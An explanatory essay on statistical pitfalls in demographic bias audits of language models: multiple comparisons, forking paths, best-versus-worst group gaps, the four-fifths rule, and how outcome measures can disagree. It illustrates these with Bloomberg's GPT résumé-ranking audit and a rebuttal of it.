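# Multiple comparisons and forking paths in studies of demographic bias in language models

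## How a bias audit can find a difference that is not there

A bias audit of a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, tests whether the model treats people differently by race, gender or another demographic trait. In a widely used design called the name-substitution audit, the auditor gives the model the same text under different names and compares the answers. Models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so any two sets of answers will differ a little. An auditor who compares enough groups, jobs and models will therefore find some differences that look too large to be due to chance, even though they are. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. A related problem, called forking paths, arises when the auditor decides how to score or group the answers only after seeing them, and would have chosen a different analysis if the answers had been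 different.

### From employers to prompts

Economists used the design on human employers first. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 with résumés from invented applicants. They started from résumés that real job seekers had posted online, removed the names and contact details, swapped schools and employers between the two cities, and sorted the results into higher and lower quality. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick first names that one racial group used far more than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race it suggested, and dropped names that many people did not associate with the expected race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black by frequency. Most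 advertisements got four résumés, two of each quality, and the researchers randomly chose which résumé in each pair carried the Black-sounding name. The outcome was whether the employer called or wrote back to offer an interview.

Across 4,870 résumés, employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because a random draw assigned the names, nothing else on the résumés could differ systematically between the two groups.

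To audit a language model, an auditor puts the résumé in a prompt instead of sending it to an employer. Suppose she has one résumé for a customer-service job and asks the model to rate the applicant from 1 to 5. She puts the name "Emily Walsh" at the top and runs the prompt 50 times, because a model's output is usually partly random and a single rating means little. She then changes only the name, to "Lakisha Washington", and runs the prompt another 50 times. The ratings average 4.0 for Emily and 3.7 for Lakisha.

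The name is the *cue*, the part of the prompt that signals group membership. A *cell* is one combination of group, task, prompt, outcome and model for which the auditor computes a result, so each of those two averages is the result for one cell. A *contrast* is one comparison between a group and a reference group on one outcome, such as the comparison between those two averages.

Real audits use many names and many tasks, since a gap between one Emily and one Lakisha might be specific to those two names. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 for salary offers, purchase prices, election odds and other numbers. They used 42 prompts and 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares 24,024 Black–White pairs of résumés, about ten times as many résumés as Bertrand and Mullainathan sent in ten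 months, and then makes a second round of comparisons by race and gender combined. Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that paper applicants cost less than live actors, which let them examine discrimination from many more angles. Language models lower the cost further, so an audit can make even more comparisons, and each one is another chance to find a difference that is not there.

### How often chance produces a gap

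To check whether chance alone could have produced the 0.3-point gap between Emily and Lakisha, suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 under each name. The standard error of the gap, meaning how much it typically varies between repeats of the experiment, is then 0.7 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.14, so the observed gap is 2.1 standard errors from zero. If the model treated the two names exactly alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about 3% of repeats.

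That 3% is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the auditor's if there is no true difference. She compares it with a *significance level*, α, usually 5%, and declares the contrast real if p is below α. If the true difference is zero, that declaration is a *false positive*. Because the calculation assumes that the model is even-handed, p = 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that it is, though people often read it that way.

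More runs per name do not lower the rate of false positives either. An even-handed model still fails the test 5% of the time. The false findings do get smaller, because with 5,000 runs per name a gap of 0.03 would reach significance, while 50 runs needed a gap of 0.27.

Now let the auditor run m tests on a model that ignores names entirely. Each test comes out non-significant with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all m come out non-significant with probability (1 − α)^m, and so

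P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

If there are no real differences and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at α = 5% is 5% for one test, 64% for 20 and 84% for 36. The expected number of false positives in m tests is m × α, or 1.8 for 36 tests. An audit that compares three groups with a reference group, for three jobs, under two wordings, on two models, already runs 36 tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts across hiring, lending and medical triage, and that none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

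Tests in one audit are rarely independent, since several contrasts usually share the same reference group. The formula is then only approximate, and it overstates the chance of at least one false positive when false positives tend to occur together. That chance is still at most m × α, however the tests depend on each other.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's name-by-name results give a good picture of what chance can do. Employers called back 15.9% of the résumés headed Brad and 5.9% of those headed Todd. Both are White men's names, with only about 70 résumés behind each. When the two economists tested whether callbacks differed among the White men's names at all, they could not reject the hypothesis that every name had the same true rate. Nobody would announce discrimination against Todds. Had the two names stood for two ethnic groups, though, somebody might well have written it up. (Their main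 racial gap is another matter: it lies about four standard errors from zero, far beyond what a few dozen comparisons would throw up.)

Splitting the data into subgroups can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. The racial gap in callbacks is nearly the same for women's names (3.26 percentage points) and men's names (3.04), but the p-values are 0.0003 and 0.0513. The p-values differ mainly because there were 3,746 résumés with women's names and only 1,124 with men's. A reader who compared only the p-values could wrongly conclude that employers discriminate against Black women but not Black men.

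### Two ways to count the errors

An auditor who runs many tests has to choose which error rate to control. She first picks a *family*, the set of tests she will correct together. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in that family. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the contrasts she declares real, counted as zero when she declares none.

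Imagine five teams that run the same 36-contrast audit on a model with 10 true differences. The figures are invented.

| Team | Declared real | False positives | At least one? | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | No | 0% |
| B | 10 | 1 | Yes | 10% |
| C | 8 | 2 | Yes | 25% |
| D | 7 | 0 | No | 0% |
| E | 10 | 1 | Yes | 10% |
| All five | | | 3 of 5 (60%) | Average 9% |

The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are both long-run averages, and the five teams stand in for endless repeats of the audit. Three of the five teams report at least one bias that the model does not have, so the family-wise error rate is 60%. The false discovery rate is only 9%, because on average about 9% of the findings on a team's list are false.

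A regulator who might act on any single contrast should care about the 60% chance of at least one false finding, while a developer who screens hundreds of contrasts for candidates to retest can accept an expected 9% of findings being false. Correction procedures limit one rate or the other by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests in the family grows. If the model has no true differences, the two rates are equal, because every declared finding is false and so any finding makes the false share 100%.

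### When the auditor runs only one test

These calculations assume that the tests can be counted. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that a researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple comparisons problem.

A test T depends on the data y and on the researcher's choices φ, such as which cases to exclude, which outcome to use and which subgroup to look at. If she fixes φ in advance, she computes T(y; φ), and a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If she computes many versions and reports the best, she is fishing. Gelman and Loken described a more innocent practice, which they wrote as T(y; φ(y)). The researcher computes only one test, but she chooses it in light of the data and would have chosen another if the data had been different. They thought most researchers work this way, take criticism of it as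 a charge of fishing, and defend themselves as if they had fixed every choice in advance.

Gelman and Loken give the example of a study testing whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, she can explain that women are more sensitive to context. She can count either result as support for her hypothesis, even though she runs only one test.

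The same thing can easily happen in an audit. Suppose an auditor hypothesizes that a model disadvantages Black applicants, and she has its ratings for nurses and accountants. She sees a gap for accountants, recalls that stereotypes concern high-status work, and tests the accountants. If the gap had appeared for nurses, she would have recalled something about trust in bedside care and tested the nurses. She can truthfully report that she calculated only one p-value. But if she always tests the job with the larger gap, and the model ignores names, that test has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of being significant, nearly double the nominal 5%. With ten jobs, the chance would be 40%.

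Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value describes how often such a result would arise in other samples, and that depends on how the researcher would have analysed those samples. I see no way for anyone who uses p-values to avoid this problem. Stating the hypothesis in advance does not solve it, because one scientific hypothesis ("the model disadvantages Black applicants") corresponds to many statistical ones. Gelman and Loken accept that the problem matters much less when true differences are large and measurements are precise.

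In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated how often flexible analysis choices produce false positives. They drew 15,000 random samples with no true effect, usually with 20 observations in each of two conditions, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses reached p < 0.05. The middle column below gives the audit equivalent of each choice.

| Freedom in the simulation | The same freedom in an audit | False-positive rate |
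|---|---|---|
| Two correlated outcomes, or their average | Rating, salary offer, or a combined score | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per condition if the first test fails | More runs after a disappointing first look | 7.7% |
| Adding a control for gender, or an interaction with it | Adjusting for job type, or splitting by it | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, reporting any two or all three | Three groups of names, reporting any two or all three | 12.6% |
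| All four freedoms together | | 60.7% |

The rate in the first row is below the 14% that three independent tests would give because its three analyses overlap. The 60.7% rate applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms and accepts any significant result, so it does not estimate the rate for a typical study. But Simmons and colleagues left out many freedoms that real researchers have, such as excluding awkward cases. Tightening the significance threshold to 1% still left the researcher who uses all four freedoms with a rate of 21.5%.

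The three psychologists also produced a false positive with real participants. After adjustment for the age of each student's father, undergraduates who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard a control song (p = 0.040). Without that adjustment, p was 0.33. Every reported number was true, but the first version of the report left out a third song, several other questions, and the fact that the psychologists had checked the results after about every ten participants.

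Researchers can make these errors in good faith. Simmons and colleagues (2011) blamed ambiguous decisions combined with wanting a result. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that many researchers, including themselves, freely admitted to dropping outcomes or conditions. They had thought this was about as wrong as jaywalking, until simulations showed it was closer to bank robbery. The 2011 paper also rejected setting a stricter threshold for each researcher degree of freedom used, because nobody can say how many contributed to a given finding. Specifying the analysis before collecting the data avoids the need to count them.

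### A real difference that may not be about race

Even when an auditor runs a single test, fixed in advance, and gets a tiny p-value, the difference in how the model responds to the two sets of names may be due to something other than race or gender. The most likely alternative is social class.

Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated this. For each first name, they looked up the share of Massachusetts babies with that name whose mothers had finished high school. They then checked whether names with better-educated mothers got more callbacks, as they should if employers were reacting to class. The correlation was negative in all four race-and-gender groups, though never significant, and they concluded that class explained little of the gap. This is a weak test because no group had more than nine names. It also relies on the mothers' actual education, although what matters is the background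 an employer imagines on reading the name.

In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether people infer social class from names. Across five surveys, 11,530 respondents judged 1,000 combinations of first and last names. They placed people with Black and Hispanic names lower in education, income or class than people with White names. Telling respondents what degree the person held did not remove the gap between Black and White names, although an Ivy League degree made it much smaller. These results do not prove that employers act on class, and Crabtree and colleagues cite work, including Butler and Homola's, suggesting that people's responses in such experiments do not depend on it.

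An auditor who selects names for the clearest racial signal will tend to select a class signal too. Gaddis (2017) found that respondents were less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly give it (Jalen, Nia) than if less educated mothers do (DaShawn, Tanisha). Haim and colleagues used the 40 names that survey respondents matched most reliably to a race and gender, and their example prompt uses "DaShawn Washington".

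Language models also seem to associate race with socioeconomic status when they read names. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested what models infer from the names in their audit. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the socioeconomic status they inferred tracked it. Morla and colleagues therefore treat any disparity as a response to everything a name signals. Correcting for multiple testing cannot separate these signals, and more runs with the same names would only measure their combined effect more precisely.

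Haim and colleagues say that their audit identifies the effect of names and does not directly identify the effect of race. Whether this matters depends on the claim being made. Under American law, it means the audit cannot show disparate treatment, which is acting on race itself. The audit can still point to disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others without sound justification. An applicant named Lakisha loses the interview whether the model responds to her race or to something else associated with her name.

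## Counting the comparisons, and the trap of comparing the best group with the worst

An auditor can work out how many false positives to expect before she runs a single prompt. Suppose she compares eight groups and makes White men the reference group, which gives her seven contrasts. She asks about ten occupations, words the question five ways, runs four models and records two outcomes from each answer, a rating and a salary offer. That makes

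7 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 2,800 tests.

This is an ordinary design, but if none of the models responds to names, she should expect 2,800 × 0.05 = 140 false positives at the 5% level.

Running each prompt more times does not increase the number of tests. If she runs every prompt 50 times, she collects 80,000 answers but still performs 2,800 tests.

The 140 false positives are an average, and they tend to cluster. The design has 400 combinations of occupation, wording, model and outcome, and all seven contrasts within a combination use the same White men's average. If that average is low by chance, several other groups will look favoured at once. If each group has the same number of runs and the noise is roughly bell-shaped, about 23% of the combinations will contain at least one false positive, and those will contain 1.5 on average. Three groups that all score above the reference group in one combination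 are therefore weaker evidence than three separate findings.

She could instead compare every group with every other. Eight groups form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so the audit grows to 11,200 tests and 560 expected false positives. The chance of at least one false positive within a single combination rises from 23% to 51%. (It would be 76% if the 28 tests were independent, but they overlap heavily.)

The fixed reference group has a drawback too. An auditor who compares everyone with White men never tests Asian women against Black men, which was the most important comparison in at least one well-known audit. If she cares about such a pair, she can name it beforehand and add one test per combination instead of 21.

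### Cells that nobody reports

Suppose the auditor runs all 2,800 tests and publishes the 20 most striking results. If the models ignore names and the tests are independent, the 20 smallest p-values will all lie below about 0.007, and the smallest will average about 0.0004. Readers who see only those 20 results will find them impressive and have no way to distinguish them from real effects.

The other 2,780 tests count because she would have published any of them that had a striking result. A workable rule is to count every comparison that could have been reported as a finding of bias. That includes the heat map she only glanced at, the wording she dropped after a pilot and the model she left out because its results were dull. She doesn't have to count a check that she would never have reported as bias, such as whether the model's answers contain a number.

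One easily overlooked multiplier is the number of cut-offs tried. An auditor who turns a rating into a pass or a fail has to pick a cut-off, and each one she tries adds another set of tests. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives results for three cut-offs on a five-point hiring score. White applicants passed less often with a cut-off of 5 and more often with a cut-off of 4, while the racial groups were nearly level with a cut-off of 3. Because the paper reports all three results, a reader can see how much depends on the cut-off. If it had reported only one, all three would still belong in the count.

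### The best of eight against the worst of eight

Many audits report only the gap between the highest and lowest groups. With eight groups, this gap is the largest of 28 pairwise differences, even though it looks like a single comparison.

Take the earlier gap of 0.3 points between Emily and Lakisha, which had a p-value of 0.03. Now suppose the auditor had run eight names, and Emily and Lakisha were simply the top and bottom of the eight. With 50 ratings per name and a standard deviation of 0.7, each average has a standard error of 0.7/√50 = 0.099. The gap between the highest and lowest of several such averages grows with the number of names, even when the model treats every name alike:

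| Names compared | Expected gap, in standard errors of one average | Expected gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 0.37 |

With eight names, an even-handed model would produce a gap of 0.3 points or more between the highest- and lowest-scoring names in about 39% of audits. The data for Emily and Lakisha are the same in both cases, but the auditor chose the two names differently.

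Morla and colleagues made a version of this mistake and published the correction. Their benchmark gives each model the same profile under six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they divided the spread across the six groups by a noise floor, meaning how far the answer moves when the identical prompt is run again. They read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. But they had measured the spread as the range of six groups and the noise floor as the difference between two runs. As the table shows, even with no disparity, a range of six is on average 2.53/1.13 = 2.25 times as large as a difference between two, which accounts for nearly all of their 2.4.

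They corrected this by computing the noise floor from as many runs as there are groups. They also added a randomization test, which checks whether the results would look similar if the group labels were shuffled. The two methods disagreed. In two cells the spread was wide compared with the corrected floor, but the groups had no consistent order. In four hiring cells the spread was unremarkable, but the randomization test showed a small, consistent effect, with White men's names scoring lowest. The spread can therefore also miss an effect, because it uses only two of the six groups and doesn't reflect whether the same group keeps coming last.

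Other summaries across many groups are inflated for the same reason. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, went through the summaries that researchers and fairness software use, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the average distance from the mean. They found that every one of them overstates the true disparity on average, and more so when some groups are small. For the variance between groups they could write down the excess exactly:

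expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

This suggests estimating the second term and subtracting it. Lum and colleagues showed that bootstrapping the uncorrected summary, which means resampling the audit's data many times and recomputing the summary, gives a badly misleading margin of error. The observed group results already contain one layer of noise, and resampling adds another, so the resampled gaps are even more inflated than the original. They derived a variance estimate that subtracts both layers. On a standard census dataset, the usual summaries showed statistically significant disparities between groups, but the corrected one did not.

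### Bloomberg's audit and the four-fifths rule

In March 2024 the Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti reported that OpenAI's GPT showed racial bias when it ranked job applicants. Many readers took the story as proof of that bias, and it is a good case for practising the arithmetic of multiple comparisons.

The reporters used voter and census data to find names that belong to one racial or ethnic group at least 90% of the time, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool. Tests Show There's Racial Bias*. They drew up 800 names, 100 for each of eight groups: men and women who were Black, White, Hispanic or Asian. Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* quotes their description of the next steps. They picked real job descriptions from Fortune 500 companies for four roles: HR specialist, software engineer, retail manager and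 financial analyst. For each role, they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés and edited them to have the same education, years of experience and last job title. They randomly gave each résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the order and asked GPT to rank the eight candidates. They did this about 1,000 times per job with GPT-3.5 and repeated the tests with GPT-4.

Bloomberg measured how often each group came first. If names made no difference, each group would come first in 12.5% of rankings. Bloomberg reported that names distinctive of Black women came first for the software job only 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best-performing group. *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, Bloomberg's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, also reports that GPT put Asian women's names first for the analyst job more than twice as often as Black men's. Bloomberg stressed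 that no group lost out in all four jobs. According to ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace*, OpenAI replied that results from an unmodified model may not reflect how its customers use it, and that businesses could remove names before submitting résumés.

Bloomberg's strongest claim was that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups by enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination. The best known of these is the *four-fifths rule* in American employment law, which compares groups' selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who are selected. Under the regulation, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints, federal agencies will generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

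The rule therefore compares each group with whichever group happened to do best, so an auditor who applies it to the lowest group is comparing the two extremes. Under the regulation, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the difference rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. People who apply the rule to language models often use the 0.8 threshold without these exceptions.

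### How an unbiased ranker fares

A program that ranks the eight résumés by drawing lots would give each group an average of 125 first places in 1,000 rankings. The counts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about √125 = 11.2. (A single group's count varies slightly less, because the eight counts must add up to 1,000, but 11.2 is the right figure for gaps between groups.) On average, the highest of the eight counts is 1.42 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest is 1.42 below it, which puts them at about 141 and 109. The ratio is 109/141 = 0.77, which is already a failure.

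How often does it fail? The ratio drops below 0.8 when the gap between the extremes exceeds roughly 28 first places, and the average gap is 32. By a normal approximation, the program that draws lots fails the four-fifths rule about 65% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the number of rankings:

| Rankings | First places each group expects | Luckiest group | Unluckiest group | Ratio | Chance of failing |
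|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 31 | 39 | 23 | 0.59 | about 99% |
| 1,000 | 125 | 141 | 109 | 0.77 | about 65% |
| 3,000 | 375 | 403 | 347 | 0.86 | about 5% |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 0.92 | under 0.1% |

Most of the problem comes from picking the best and worst groups after seeing the results. If the auditor names two groups in advance, such as Black women and White men, the chance that either group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the other's in 1,000 rankings is about 8%.

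The choice of "ranked first" as the outcome also matters, because only one candidate in eight can come first and a ratio of two small shares is unstable. If Bloomberg had counted how often each group finished in the top half, chance alone would have given each group an average of 500 successes in 1,000 rankings. The luckiest and unluckiest groups would have had about 524 and 476, a ratio of 0.91, and the program that draws lots would almost never have failed.

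Bloomberg's audit tested four jobs on each of two models, for eight combinations in all. A model that ranked at random would fail the four-fifths rule in about five of them. According to Lerner, Bloomberg reported bias in every combination except retail managers ranked by GPT-4. Suppose that GPT was truly biased in two of the eight and ranked at random in the other six. If the four-fifths rule were the only criterion, seven or more of the eight would still fail about a third of the time.

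Requiring statistical significance too, as the regulation envisages, doesn't solve the problem if the auditor uses an ordinary test for two groups. In the 1,000 rankings, a gap of about 29 first places is significant under such a test, but the average gap between the best and worst groups is larger than that. The program that draws lots would therefore fail both requirements about 60% of the time. To hold the error rate at 5% when comparing the best group with the worst, the auditor has to require a gap of about 48 first places, for example 149 against 101. This threshold comes from the studentized range, but she can also find it by simulating a few thousand unbiased audits and seeing what gaps they produce.

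Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied the rule together with a significance test on a much larger scale. They used data on about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends or rejects applicants based on how they play online games. The software is not a language model. Across all applications, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule. But American guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job, so the researchers tested each position that had enough data. They flagged a group if its ratio to the most successful group was below 0.8 and the difference was significant at the 5% level. They ran 3,280 such tests for the four largest groups.

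They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate:

| Group | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

For Hispanic applicants, the correction reduced the number of flagged positions from 46 to about six, so without it the paper would have reported a problem that mostly isn't there. For Black applicants, about 82 positions remained flagged, far too many to be due to chance. The correction may still be a little lenient, because it accounts for the number of tests but not for the fact that each p-value comes from a two-group test against whichever group did best in that position. Among four equally treated groups of equal size, the best and worst differ significantly on such a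 test about 20% of the time.

### The rebuttal, and a conflict over one cell

Lerner's article appeared in April 2024 on the website of interviewing.io, a recruiting company that sells mock interviews to software engineers and introduces the strong performers to employers. The company has an interest in the subject, because it earns money from an alternative to reading résumés, and it had already published a piece arguing that AI cannot do hiring. In the rebuttal, Lerner cleared ChatGPT of racism but argued that it is bad at recruiting.

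Lerner pointed out that Bloomberg had not tested for statistical significance. Using the counts that Bloomberg had published, she ran a chi-square test in each of the eight cells. The test adds up, over the eight groups, the squared difference between the actual and expected number of first places, divided by the expected number. A large total means that the counts are more uneven than lots would produce. Because it uses all eight groups at once, it avoids the trap of picking out the extremes. Her p-values were:

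| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

Two of the eight cells in Lerner's table are significant, and both would remain significant after any reasonable correction, including Bonferroni, which here means dividing the 5% level by eight. This contradicts her article's opening claim that there was no evidence of racial bias in Bloomberg's data.

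The financial analyst result can be checked against Best of AI's *ChatGPT isn't free of racial bias in job hiring* (2024), a summary of Business Insider's coverage, which gives Asian women 17.2% of first places and Black men 7.6%. The summary does not name the job, but the figures fit Bloomberg's statement that Asian women came first for the analyst job more than twice as often as Black men. In 1,000 rankings, those two groups alone contribute 47²/125 + 49²/125 = 36.9 to the chi-square total, so the p-value is below 0.00001 whatever the results for the other six groups. The gap of 96 first places is also twice the 48 required when comparing the best group with the worst. Bloomberg therefore found a real difference, at least in how GPT-3.5 ranked these résumés for this job posting.

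A significant chi-square does not show that the difference is racial, because the eight groups combine race and gender. Bloomberg reported that GPT seldom put men's names first for the HR job. A preference for women of every race could therefore produce the tiny p-value for that job, which Lerner's table labels as racial bias.

The six non-significant results also don't show that race made no difference, since a test for any unevenness among eight groups is poor at detecting a particular pattern. If each of the two Black groups came first 110 times in 1,000 rankings and the other six groups 130 times each, the chi-square test would give p = 0.68, while a single test of Black names against all others would give p = 0.03. An auditor can use the more sensitive test only if she chose it beforehand, because there are many ways to divide eight groups in two and some division will usually look uneven.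 Lerner acknowledged in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might reveal a bias that 1,000 could not.

Lerner gives two p-values for GPT-4 in the software engineering job, 0.2442 in the text and 0.1658 in her table, though she says she used the same method for both. Neither is significant, so her conclusion about this result is the same either way, but at least one of the numbers must be wrong or come from different data.

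There is a bigger conflict with Bloomberg's account. If Black women came first 11% of the time, and that was 36% less often than the best group, the best group must have come first about 0.11/0.64 = 17% of the time. Some group will do as badly as 11% in about half of all unbiased audits of this size, but a best group at 17% is harder to explain by chance. With 172 and 110 first places for these two groups, the chi-square total is at least 20.8 even if the remaining six share the rest equally, and p is at most about 0.004. If Bloomberg's percentages were rounded in the least favourable way, p could be as high as 0.04.

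Lerner's p-value for GPT-3.5 in this job is 0.47. In 1,000 rankings, a p-value that high is possible only if no group came first more than about 15% of the time. Her GPT-4 values do not fit Bloomberg's percentages either, so the conflict remains whichever model Bloomberg meant by "GPT". Perhaps Bloomberg's percentages describe a different set of rankings from the one Lerner tested, or perhaps Bloomberg or Lerner made a mistake. The story's data and analysis notebooks are in Bloomberg's *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024), and recounting how often each group came first for that job would show which explanation is right. Neither the 36% nor the 0.47 is safe to cite until someone does that.

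## Choosing the outcome measure

Bloomberg counted how often each group ranked first, but it could have compared average ranks instead. Every auditor has to choose an *outcome measure*, the number used to score bias. Common measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a model is biased and which group it hurts.

### Eight measures on one table of answers

Suppose an auditor asks a model to rate ten résumés from 1 to 5. She submits each résumé four times, once with no name and once each with a White, a Black and a Hispanic name. The employer interviews anyone rated 4 or higher, so she counts those ratings as a yes. To leave out random variation for now, assume the model always gives the same rating to the same prompt. The ratings are invented.

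| Name | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, or none | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Black | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Hispanic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 8 |

Write w and b for the ratings under the White and Black names, and p for the share of yeses. Eight common measures then give these results:

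| Measure | Formula | Result | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating gap | mean(b) − mean(w) | 0 | No bias |
| Difference in yes rates | p(Black) − p(White) | −20 points | Hurts Black applicants |
| Selection ratio | p(Black) / p(White) | 0.75 | Hurts Black applicants |
| Rank position | mean rank among the three names, ties shared | Black 1.8, White 1.9, Hispanic 2.3 | Slightly favours Black applicants, hurts Hispanic ones |
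| Flip rate | share of résumés where b and w give different yes/no answers | 40% | Names matter, direction unknown |
| Mean absolute gap | mean of b − w, ignoring the sign | 0.8 points | Names matter, direction unknown |
| Largest gap | highest group mean − lowest group mean | 0.3 points | Hurts Hispanic applicants |
| Net bias | share of no-name noes that become yes − share of no-name yeses that become no | 1/2 − 3/8 = +12.5 points | Favours Black applicants |

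All eight results are correct. The Black name lowers the rating on three résumés and raises it on four, and these changes cancel out, so the mean rating is the same for both names. But applicants need a rating of at least 4 to get an interview. All three reductions take the rating below 4, while only one of the four increases brings it up to 4 or higher, so the Black name gets two fewer interviews than the White name. If the employer interviewed only people rated 5, the Black name would get four interviews and the White name one.

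The selection ratio compares the same yes rates as the difference does, but its value depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a model invites 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants, Black applicants are invited at 0.75 times the White rate and rejected at twice the White rate.

Net bias is positive, even though the Black name leads to fewer interviews, because its two shares have different denominators. Without a name, the model rejected two résumés, so changing one of them to a yes adds 50 points. It accepted eight, so changing three of them to a no subtracts 37.5. If the auditor divided both counts by all ten résumés, she would get −20 points, the same as the difference in yes rates.

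### What each measure shows when there is no bias

Real ratings vary from run to run, and some measures turn that variation into apparent bias. The mean rating gap can fall on either side of zero by chance, so over many audits of an even-handed model the errors average out. The mean absolute gap drops the sign, so the errors add up instead. If a gap has standard error s and the true difference is zero, its average size is

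s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × s.

In the earlier example of Emily and Lakisha, with 50 ratings per name and a standard deviation of 0.7, s was 0.14, so an even-handed model would show an average absolute gap of 0.11 points. Adding more résumés doesn't reduce this gap. With 1,000 résumés, each rated 50 times per name, the auditor would get 0.11 again, very precisely, and it would be significantly greater than zero on an ordinary test. Only more runs per name reduce the gap, and she needs four times as many to halve it.

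Flip rates have the same problem. If the probability of a yes answer to a résumé is p whatever the name, single answers for two different names will differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Measure | Average if names make no difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating gap, difference in yes rates | 0 | 0 |
| Rank position | the same for every group | 2 with three groups |
| Selection ratio, groups named beforehand | about 1 | about 1 |
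| Flip rate, one answer per name | 2p(1 − p) | 32% if p is 80% |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.80 standard errors of the gap | 0.11 points |
| Largest gap among eight groups | 2.85 standard errors of one group's mean | 0.28 points |
| Net bias with separate denominators | above or below 0, depending on the baseline | +30 points |

Net bias has a sign, but it can still be +30 points, as in the last row, when names make no difference. Suppose the model accepts 80 of 100 résumés without a name. If names make no difference, adding them only repeats the test, and a yes followed by a no is as likely as a no followed by a yes. Say eight résumés change in each direction. Eight of the 20 noes become yeses (40%) and eight of the 80 yeses become noes (10%), for a net bias of +30 points. If the model had first rejected 80 résumés, the same random changes would have given −30.

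An auditor using one of these measures has to compare it with the value an even-handed model would produce, not with zero. She can estimate that value by shuffling the name labels among each résumé's runs and recomputing the measure, repeating both steps a few thousand times. Measuring the noise floor gives another estimate.

### Police dispatch and the mean absolute gap

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, relied heavily on the mean absolute gap. They wrote transcripts of 15 emergency calls, each in two versions, and had language models assign a priority from 1 (no police response) to 5 (immediate specialised response). In the five calls about religion, one version mentioned Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In the five about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no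 race. In the five about gender, one version had a woman where the other had a man. They ran each version 30 times on each of 11 models in both English and Mandarin, which gave 19,800 answers and 330 contrasts.

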